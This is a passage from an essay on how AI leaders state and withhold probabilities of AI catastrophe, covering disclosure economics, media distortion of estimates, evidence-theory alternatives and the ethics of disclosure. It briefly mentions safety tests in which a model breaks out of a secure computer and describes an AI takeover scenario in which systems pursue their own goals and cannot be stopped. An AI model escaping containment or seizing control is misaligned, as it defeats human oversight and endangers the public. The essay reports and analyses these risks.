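Altman might prefer a vague answer because a clear one would harm his interests. Economists have studied when a listener should be suspicious of someone who withholds information, and the answer depends on whether anyone can check the facts.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Sanford Grossman published a similar theory the same year. For example, suppose a used-car seller can hide a car's inspection certificate but can't forge it. The certificates rate cars from 0 to 5, and each rating is equally common.

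If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, at 2.5, everyone selling a car rated 3 or more will show the certificate. Buyers then realise that the hidden ratings run from 0 to 2 and average 1, so sellers with a 2 gain by revealing it. That leaves only 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so sellers with a 1 gain by revealing it too. In the end only sellers with a 0 keep quiet, and buyers know that a car without a certificate is a 0.

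The same reasoning applies to an AI company's safety tests. If everybody knows that a company has tested whether its new model can break out of a secure computer, and that an auditor could inspect the results, the company's silence suggests that the model broke out.

Altman may not have a number at all, so his vague answer doesn't show that he has a frightening one in mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive has a high credence in catastrophe, a 40% chance that he has a low one and a 40% chance that he has none he could state. If only executives with low credences speak up, silence raises the probability of a high credence from 20% to 33%, which is some evidence but far from proof.

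The theory also requires listeners to know what the speaker wants them to believe. Car sellers always want a higher rating, but if executives gain by frightening people, the ones who keep quiet will be those who give catastrophe a low probability.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

The most important difference is that nobody can verify what an executive believes. An executive who thinks the risk is 20% can say 2%, and nobody can prove him wrong by looking at the world. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions in economics, one about speakers who can withhold information but not lie, and one about speakers who can say anything without penalty. Statements of p(doom) fit the second much better.

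In that case, words may carry no information. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a company that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the company learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker can still convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

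Suppose a regulator wants safety rules that suit an executive's private estimate of the risk, which the regulator thinks is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The executive wants rules suited to a risk 4 percentage points lower than his estimate. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rules it wants and the rules it gets. If the regulator trusted exact numbers, an executive who believed 20% would say 16%. The regulator would learn to add 4 points, the executive would then subtract 8, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

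Two rough messages can remain credible, "below 28%" and "above 28%". The regulator sets rules for the middle of whichever range it hears, 14% or 34%. An executive at exactly 28% wants rules for 24%, which is halfway between 14% and 34%, so he doesn't care which message he sends. Everyone below 28% prefers to send the lower message and everyone above it prefers the higher one, so neither group has a reason to lie.

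| How much lower the executive wants the regulator to go | Most detailed messages the regulator can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact credence |
| 1 point | 0–16%, 16–28%, 28–36%, 36–40% |
| 4 points | 0–28%, 28–40% |
| 10 points or more | None |

In the 4-point case, an executive who privately believes the risk is 25% will put himself in the lower group, along with one who believes it is 1%. The regulator can't tell the two executives apart, though he isn't deceived, because he knows how wide the lower range is. "Very low" may be the same kind of answer. An executive who is neither confused nor dishonest could still give it if a more exact answer would bring stricter rules than he wants.

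The model describes what listeners can infer from any wording, so it also casts doubt on numbers. If every worried executive says "25%" and every calm one says "2%", listeners learn no more from the figures than they would from "high" and "low". "10 to 25%" conveys 2.32 bits only if listeners can take it literally, and they often can't when the speaker has a stake in the answer. A number still has an advantage over "very low", because listeners at least know what the speaker has claimed.

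Sobel and Crawford also found, under some further assumptions, that before the speaker learns his information, both sides can expect to do best on average with the most detailed messages their differing interests allow. An executive who could commit in advance to speaking in detail would therefore have reason to do so, even though he would later be tempted to shade his answer.

In practice, an executive's belief may leave a record. If he tells a reporter 2% after writing 20% in an email, a court or a former colleague could make the email public. That makes lying riskier and his position a little more like the car seller's. But an executive who fears exposure can also protect himself by never writing a number down.

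### How people interpret silence and vagueness

Real listeners are less suspicious than the ones in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players shared favourable information and withheld the rest. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on the game's results.

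Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested vague answers as well as silence. In a Munich laboratory, 158 people played 15 rounds of a game in pairs. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 0 to 5, and the other, the guesser, tried to guess it. Senders did better when the guess was high, and guessers did better when it was accurate. Senders could always stay silent, but if they answered, one version of the game let them give any range that included the true number, while the other required the exact number.

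Senders who could give a range usually ran it from the true number up to 5, so someone with a 2 would say "2 to 5". A shrewd guesser realised that a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5", and so guessed 2. A naive one guessed the middle of the range, 3.5. The researchers classed 57% of guessers as shrewd. On average, people given a range or no answer guessed about a quarter of the way up the possible numbers, while the true number was 13% of the way up.

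An executive who believes 20% and wants to sound calm could use the same trick, truthfully saying "anything up to 20%" and leaving a naive listener to settle on about 10%. Hedged ranges can therefore mislead too, so it helps to ask which part of the range the speaker finds most plausible.

Requiring exact numbers had mixed results in the experiment. Senders revealed something 75% of the time when they could use ranges, but only 51.5% of the time when they had to be exact. Still, naive guessers made smaller mistakes under the stricter rule. Across all guessers, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable, but it was clear when the researchers looked only at senders who had played in their own interest.

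This result may not apply directly to interviews with executives, who can lie, because the software stopped senders from lying. But the drop in disclosure is a reason not to insist on a single figure. A reporter who accepts only an exact percentage makes it easier for an executive to say nothing, and may miss a range the executive would have given.

The players also saw the true number after every round, and guessers got better with experience. The public never gets this feedback, because nobody announces what an executive believed when he called the risk very low. People who take such answers at face value may keep doing so for years.

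### When there is nothing sharper to report

All of this is fair to an executive who has a number and hides it. But a vague phrase may be a complete and honest report of what the speaker believes, in which case it hides nothing. Kent, who spent years trying to get his colleagues to state odds, made an exception for this case. When the evidence shows only that an event is neither certain nor impossible, he thought the analyst should call it "possible" without adding odds. He hoped the word would prompt readers to prepare for the event, provided analysts had not weakened it by using it for trivial matters.

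Kent approved of statisticians who define "possible" as "non-zero probability", so Ibrahim's "not zero" is almost exactly the answer he recommended. His main rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible", because a phrase like "serious possibility" suggests odds without stating them. He would have been less happy with "very low" and Hassabis's "probably non-negligible", which do the same. A speaker who uses either phrase is claiming more than that catastrophe is possible, and must have some idea of the odds.

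A speaker may also give a vague answer because he never worked out a sharper one. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied speakers who must put effort into learning something before they talk about it. Someone who would only withhold the details has little reason to learn them. An executive who says he has no estimate may therefore be sincere, but he may have none partly because he chose not to work out a number that would only cause him trouble.

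Even a speaker whose belief is imprecise could express it more clearly with a wide range than with a vague answer. In the example with five possible credences, the listener assumed the speaker had settled on one. Suppose instead that the speaker's credence may be imprecise and cover any run of neighbouring values, such as 1–10% or 0.01–50%. There are 15 such runs, including the single values, and the listener considers them equally likely.

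| Answer | Beliefs still possible | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-zero" | 15 | 0 bits |
| "Very low", meaning 1% or less throughout | 6 | 1.32 bits |
| "Anywhere from 0.01% to 50%" | 1 | 3.91 bits |

The widest range conveys the most, because it shows exactly how uncertain the speaker is. A listener who hears "non-zero" can't tell whether the speaker is sure the risk is tiny or can't rule out 50%. It is alarming to learn that someone who runs an AI company can't rule out 50%, even though that isn't an estimate.

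Even a speaker who says he can't name the ends of a range can usually say whether some figures would surprise him. Hassabis would presumably reject an estimate of one in a billion, and Altman has denied that OpenAI has taken a 10% risk. A rough range would describe either man's belief better than "not zero" or "very low".

Officials pressed Kent's analysts for answers, saying that nobody expected them to be accurate, but that if they refused, the officials would have to ask people who knew far less. The analysts usually gave in, but they called the result a planning assumption instead of an estimate, gave ranges and stated where their evidence ended. Once, when they had to guess how another country might divide up a stockpile of nuclear material that did not yet exist, they worried that somebody would separate the tables from the warnings, so they printed a caution in red across the tables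 themselves.

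## Do such numbers mislead the public, and can better wording prevent it?

Kent's analysts could print a caution across their own tables, but someone who gives a p(doom) in public can't control how other people repeat it. Journalists may drop the date or the conditions, and listeners may mistake a guess for a measurement. Hassabis gives no number because he fears this false precision. In autumn 2026, two well-known safety researchers did give numbers, which reached far more people than such estimates usually do. Neither researcher runs a company, but the same could happen to any executive's estimate.

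### One in ten within a decade

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

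Hubinger's estimate was clearer than most of the executives' answers because it named an event and a deadline. But it left out the conditions, and "over 10%" has no upper limit, so it fits 11% as well as 90%. Other people soon changed the parts he had included. The next day Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, which is a far weaker claim. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) made the claim stronger by changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which keeps the 10% but cuts the time by more than half.

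Shendruk's main complaint is that the figure sounds scientific. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says it rests on the speaker's reputation instead of data.

Gold (2026) similarly argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage implies expertise and evidence. He thinks most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, will assume it is an expert estimate. He also thinks it suggests the kind of evidence epidemiologists had during the Covid pandemic, whereas Hubinger had mostly his own judgement. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain them without "a made-up probability". He recommends a response by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

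Gold and Shendruk are right that nobody measured the 10%. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Gold's point that Hubinger only left college in 2019 is weaker, because if no one has a record of predicting extinctions, a longer career wouldn't have given him one.

Leaving out the number may not solve the problem. "AI could kill all humans" also sounds like an expert finding when Anthropic's head of alignment science says it, and each listener then has to guess how likely he thinks it is. After Coxon's warning, a commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he had not explained how the decision-makers ignored the warning signs, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". These critics wanted details they could check, which neither a percentage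 nor a frightening sentence provides.

Shendruk's article is also an example of how easily a number loses its meaning. She warns against treating p(doom) figures as statistics, but her table presents them as if they all measured the same thing. She defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists famous people's estimates, including 10–25% for Amodei and "more than 0%" for Altman. The table has no column for the event or the date. A reader would conclude that Amodei was talking about extinction, although his best-known figure was for things going "really, really badly".

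Gold expects the public to believe such numbers too readily, but some people who worry about AI fear that numbers make the public stop listening. The forum essay *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"* argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that when a speaker attaches one to a strange claim, they reject both the number and the claim. It recommends plain warnings such as "It's risky." One commenter added that p(doom) encourages fatalism because it sounds like a constant of nature instead of something people can change. Gold and the essay could both be right about different listeners, but neither offers any data.

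Axios compares Hubinger's statement to a warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The comparison explains why people were alarmed, since almost nobody would accept such a risk from an aircraft. But it misleads people about where the number comes from, because Boeing's head of safety would have evidence from test flights and crash investigations, and Hubinger has nothing comparable. Still, passengers would hardly feel safer if the head of safety admitted that the one in ten was a guess because nobody had worked out how to test the aircraft.

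### A lecture and its headlines

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, is more careful with numbers than most people who give such estimates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He gave these figures in a footnote, where he explained that they expressed his subjective beliefs and his rough sense of the size of the problem. He did not claim to have a model that produced "precise or stable estimates".

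In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. He began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover. A week later he gave more estimates in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

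| Event | Period | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of control | One year from September | All things considered | 4% | Christiano |
| Irreversible loss of control | Three years from September | All things considered | 15% | Christiano |
| AI takeover | Three years from November | Companies build as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
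| AI takeover | Three years from November | Governments slow development | "exceptionally high" | Wells |
| AI takeover | One year from November | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year from November | No precautions that would slow companies much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | Patel |
| Superintelligence | One year from November | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Patel |

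The conditions on the 50% figure make a large difference. If Christiano still put the overall three-year risk at 15% in November, he could have given the fastest kind of development at most a 30% chance, because 30% × 50% is already 15%, which leaves no risk from slower development. Since he called the risk "exceptionally high" even if governments respond, his overall estimate had probably risen since September. He didn't say by how much, so anyone who wanted a three-year figure from the lecture had only the conditional 50%.

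The separate estimates also show some of his reasoning. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a takeover risk above 10% imply that he thinks superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time, at least without precautions. Someone who disagrees can ask whether he is wrong about how soon superintelligence will arrive or about what would happen afterwards.

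In the most widely quoted line, Christiano told the audience that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, stayed close to his words but is easy to misread. The most likely cause of death can still be less likely than all the others combined. If someone had a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20% chance of dying of heart disease and a smaller chance of dying of each other cause, an AI accident would be the most likely cause, even though there would be a 75% chance that something else killed them.

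Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", is more clearly wrong. Even with the fastest development, Christiano put a takeover within three years at about 50%, and he thought many deaths were only reasonably likely to follow. If "reasonably likely" means 70%, the chance of a takeover followed by many deaths is 35%.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than the board member's podcast remark, which the article quotes accurately. "More like 10% than 1%" covers a wide range, starting at 5.5% if we compare the numbers by subtraction and at about 3.2% if we compare them by ratio. By ratio, his September estimate of 4% was already more like 10% than 1%. A reader who saw 4% in September and "about 10%" in November would think he had more than doubled his estimate in two months. He may have, since he also called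 the previous few months "extremely alarming", but the remark doesn't show it.

The worst distortion was a misattributed quotation. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reported the coin flip with its condition and three-year limit, and the September figures with Christiano's warning about them. The article also quoted Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, who saw "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

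Four days later, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) cited that article but attributed Shlegeris's sentence to Christiano. It also suggested that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had been describing what would happen over three years if companies took no care, so Wilkins presented his worst case as the best case and shortened the period by two years. The next day, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал repeated the 20% as Christiano's in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026).

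No wording could have prevented Christiano from being credited with another man's estimate. But a headline can include a condition. The full headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) ended "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps", and the article explained that the 10% and the 50% covered different periods. Christiano could also have made the journalists' job easier. A speaker who gives a dramatic estimate for one scenario should give an overall estimate at the same time, so that people looking for a single number can use that one.

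### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Executives might worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit how little supports their estimates. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty about a figure reduces trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain.

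People who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. On this evidence, an executive would lose little trust by saying "5% to 30%", and may lose more by saying "there is a lot of uncertainty about this".

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found a similar difference between ways of expressing uncertainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones. But participants didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely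 to pick the one whose advice was uncertain than the one who claimed certainty.

Executives would do better to state a range confidently than to apologise for it. People will probably respond better to "I put it between 5% and 30%" than to "I'm not sure, but maybe 15%", even though the first answer expresses more uncertainty.

These results apply only partly to extinction. Statisticians can usually calculate the margin of error in an immigration figure, and it is small compared with the hundredfold disagreements among forecasters of AI catastrophe. People might take a range of 0.1% to 30% as an admission that the speaker knows nothing. Extinction is also outside everyone's experience, while most people are somewhat familiar with official statistics and everyday forecasts. When researchers asked the public for odds instead of a percentage, estimates of the chance of extinction fell about a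 million-fold, which suggests that the format matters far more for extinction than for familiar subjects.

Trusting a number is also different from understanding it. Van der Bles and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether honesty about uncertainty damages trust in figures that deserve it. If Gold is right, Hubinger's 10% deserves very little trust, and the finding that a range hardly reduces trust should worry us, because an executive could add "5% to 30%" to a guess without making the public trust it much less.

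An experiment could test Gold's fear by showing each person one of three versions of Hubinger's statement: with the number, without it, or with the number and a sentence explaining that it is a personal judgement. Researchers could then ask people what Hubinger had claimed, how they thought he had arrived at it, and how likely they themselves considered extinction. The results would support Gold if seeing the bare number made people more likely to think Hubinger had calculated it, and would support the forum essay if seeing it made them more likely to dismiss the whole warning.

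### Belief and Plausibility

Better wording may need more than one number. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in May 2026 that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces we haven't seen.

One of the three faces we have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next roll will show a star. Lohn uses two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and Plausibility is the share that doesn't count against it. We know of only one star among the six faces, so the Belief is 1/6. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three faces we haven't seen.

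For AI, Lohn would replace a p(doom) with three numbers, [C, N, I]. C is how certain an expert is that there will be a catastrophe, N is how certain the expert is that there won't be one, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, and the other quantities follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C/(C + N)

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and its probability is (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3, as before. Two experts might both say that the probability of catastrophe is 25%, but one may mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula gives 0.25/1 for the first and 0.001/0.004 for the second, which both equal 25%. But the first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks most of it points to safety, while the second has hardly any evidence, and what little there is counts three to one against catastrophe.

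A policymaker would want to know about this difference. The first expert has nothing left to learn, so more research would be a waste of money, but it could completely change the second expert's estimate. The Axios account of lab shorthand suggests that Amodei's 25% is like the second expert's. If it is, he could have made that clear by adding that the evidence is very thin.

The three numbers can also show what people disagree about. Lohn considers the worried and sceptical groups from the 2023 forecasting project, using estimates of 25% and 0.1%. The worried group could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe, and the 250-fold difference between their estimates would come only from disagreement about the strength of the case against it. Lohn doubts the groups thought this, but nobody can tell from their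 probabilities alone.

His formula has a serious weakness because it ignores I. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25%" might really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. For them the formula gives 0.25/0.25, or 100%. It gives the same result for anyone with even the slightest evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Another common method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives C + I/2. This avoids the problem, but the two experts no longer agree.

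| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

An expert who has given only a probability must supply at least one more number for us to work out their triplet. Lohn suggests asking how plausible the catastrophe is, or what fraction of the necessary information the expert has. But an expert who can't justify "25%" probably can't justify "I know 0.4% of what I would need to know" either. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them.

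An analyst has to make more guesses to combine several experts' estimates. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they put all their remaining certainty on safety, they are 85% and 80% certain of safety. Multiplying the matching figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Belief stays at 3% and the Plausibility rises to 32%.

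The analyst might instead treat everything the experts didn't assign to catastrophe as ignorance, or might judge the experts only 30% reliable, multiply their certainties by 0.3 and count the other 70% as ignorance. A third method, logarithmic pooling, is meant for experts who have looked at the same evidence, and works rather like an average.

| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
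|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, but experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of safety, but experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

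Two experts who say 15% and 20% can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on choices neither expert made. Dempster's rule gives a figure well below both because it treats each estimate as an independent reason to expect safety. AI experts have mostly read the same papers and watched the same models, so their estimates are not independent, and pooling them is usually more sensible.

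Dempster's rule can also produce nonsense. Lohn mentions paradoxical outcomes and cites a 1986 article by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who imagined two doctors examining a patient. One is 99% sure the patient has meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both consider possible. Multiplying their 1% chances gives it 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict between the doctors. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives a 100% chance of a tumour, though both doctors thought one very unlikely.

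This can't happen with Lohn's triplets, because they allow only two outcomes. If both experts assign very little to catastrophe, there is little conflict to discard, and the combined Belief stays low. But "doom" covers several outcomes, and the paradox returns when they are separated. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that people will flourish alongside AI, another is 99% sure that people will survive but lose control to it, and each gives extinction 1%. Dempster's rule would combine these into certainty of extinction. Yager's rule would instead report 99.99% ignorance, which is safer but gives a government almost no information.

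"Plausibility" may also be a poor word to use in public. It is familiar, as Lohn says, but in ordinary speech "plausible" doesn't mean "not yet ruled out". In the [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] example, an honest expert would have to say that catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, and given the coverage of Christiano's coin flip, that figure could easily become a headline. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate stronger policies, but people who took 99.7% for a probability would be badly misled.

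In the best part of the proposal, which needs no arithmetic, Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An executive could answer each of these two questions about evidence in a sentence. The public would then know whether "25%" is a judgement based on a lot of conflicting evidence or a way of saying that nobody knows.

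### Rewriting one answer

In a good public estimate, the speaker would therefore state the event, the date, the condition, the range, the strength of the evidence and what would change their mind. The table compares Amodei's September 2025 answer with what Christiano said about a takeover within three years.

| Part | Amodei | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Things go "really, really badly" | AI systems take over and people can't stop them |
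| Date | Not given with the estimate | Within three years |
| Condition | Not given with the estimate | Companies build as fast as they can |
| Range | 25%; in 2023, 10–25% | "something like a coin flip" |
| Strength of the evidence | Not given with the estimate | His September figures were subjective, with no precise model behind them |
| What would change it | Not given with the estimate | Governments slowing development would lower it |

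Christiano's answer is also incomplete, since he gave no lower or upper limit. But he said something under every heading with no better data about the future than Amodei had, so deep uncertainty doesn't explain why Amodei's answer has so many gaps.

It is tempting to fill them from what Amodei has done since. His essay of November 2026 suggests that AI building its own successors would raise his estimate, and the delay in training suggests that he thinks a slower pace would lower it. But he gave the 25% more than a year earlier and may have had other dangers in mind, so an honest rewriting has to leave the gaps visible:

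> In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, and the chance that they go very well at 75%. **[Event: does this mean extinction, a permanent loss of control, or any very large disaster?]** **[Date: by when?]** **[Condition: if companies continue at their present speed, or after whatever slowdown he expects?]** In 2023 he gave a range of 10–25%. **[Range: what are the lowest and highest figures he would now consider reasonable?]** **[Evidence: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?]** **[Change: which test result, government decision or discovery would raise or lower the figure, and by roughly how much?]**

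## If an estimate is uncertain, can it still be owed to the public?

Amodei could probably fill most of those gaps in an afternoon. Whether he has to is a moral question, and the answer depends on which duty people have in mind.

Nine in ten doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, according to a 1961 survey in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore (2018) cites the survey as a reminder that experts often don't trust lay people.

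A doctor like this can fail a patient in several ways. He can deceive her by saying the lump is harmless, change the subject when she asks what it is, or, if she never asks, send her home without telling her what he knows. An executive might likewise have a duty not to deceive the public about the risk from AI, a duty to answer questions about it, or a duty to speak up before anybody asks.

People also disagree about what he would have to tell the public. It could be a number, such as 25%, or a rough magnitude, such as "more than one in a hundred". It could be an explanation of what he thinks would go wrong and why. Or it could be the underlying evidence, the only one of these that outsiders can check, such as the results of a test in which a model broke out of a secure computer.

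### A senator asks for numbers

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a closed-door forum on AI and doomsday by asking all participants for their p(doom). According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers were "all over the place", and some people declined to give one. One participant called the experience "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject came up but would not give his own figure. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and did not include the question.

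The guests had very different interests. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan were also due to speak, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Grapples With AI's Existential Threats Amid Industry's Dueling Narratives* (2023).

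Schumer had about as strong a claim to an answer as anyone, because he was deciding what laws to write. He asked in private, and although somebody told Axios about it the same day, the public never learned who had said what. His silence is easier to excuse than an AI company's would be, because he was not building the technology.

### The case for disclosure

That difference is the basis of the argument for disclosure, which runs as follows:

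1. The executive imposes a risk of catastrophe on other people.
2. He has a belief about the size of that risk, and it guides what his company does.
3. People exposed to a risk are entitled to hear whatever the person imposing it knows or believes that would help them judge it.
4. His belief would help them judge it.
5. He therefore owes them his belief, along with an account of how uncertain it is.

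The argument does not require the belief to be precise or well founded. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and the estimate's uncertainty does not by itself contradict any of them.

### Does an executive impose a risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. No one could calculate the odds in Altman's case, but far more lives were at stake, and he had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

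One objection is that everybody imposes small risks on everybody else. Crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914, yet pedestrians don't owe the public an estimate of that risk. Häggström accepts this and would not worry about a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance is more worrying, because if eight billion people could die, it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström doesn't treat that figure as decisive, since philosophers still argue about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

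An executive could therefore say that the risk he imposes is too small to mention, but he would then be giving a rough estimate of its magnitude, and a fairly bold one. He can't use that claim to escape the duty to give such an estimate.

It also matters whether an estimate covers one model or AI development as a whole. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would accept in return for continued AI development, at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. An executive may therefore truthfully say that his next model is safe enough while leaving out most of the danger from the whole series of releases.

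He might instead argue that less careful rivals would take his company's place if it stopped. That argument compares two risks, so he needs a rough idea of both to make it. It would be unfair of him to use his estimate to justify building the technology and then call the same estimate too uncertain to share.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic may qualify, since a pedestrian who puts up with other people's cars also benefits from ambulances and deliveries. AI is harder to justify this way, because a farmer who never uses a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company and gets much less in return.

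Hansson's view supports disclosure, because nobody can tell whether the arrangement is to their advantage without some idea of the risk. But he also denies that multiplying probabilities by outcomes can settle whether a risk is acceptable. On his account, an executive who disclosed an estimate would also have to explain who benefits and why the arrangement is fair.

Asking everyone's permission is not a realistic alternative, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. Häggström cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström would settle for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risk. He also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on people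 who want to restrict developers. Under either rule, voters would need to hear what the developers believe.

### Too weak to publish, but good enough to use

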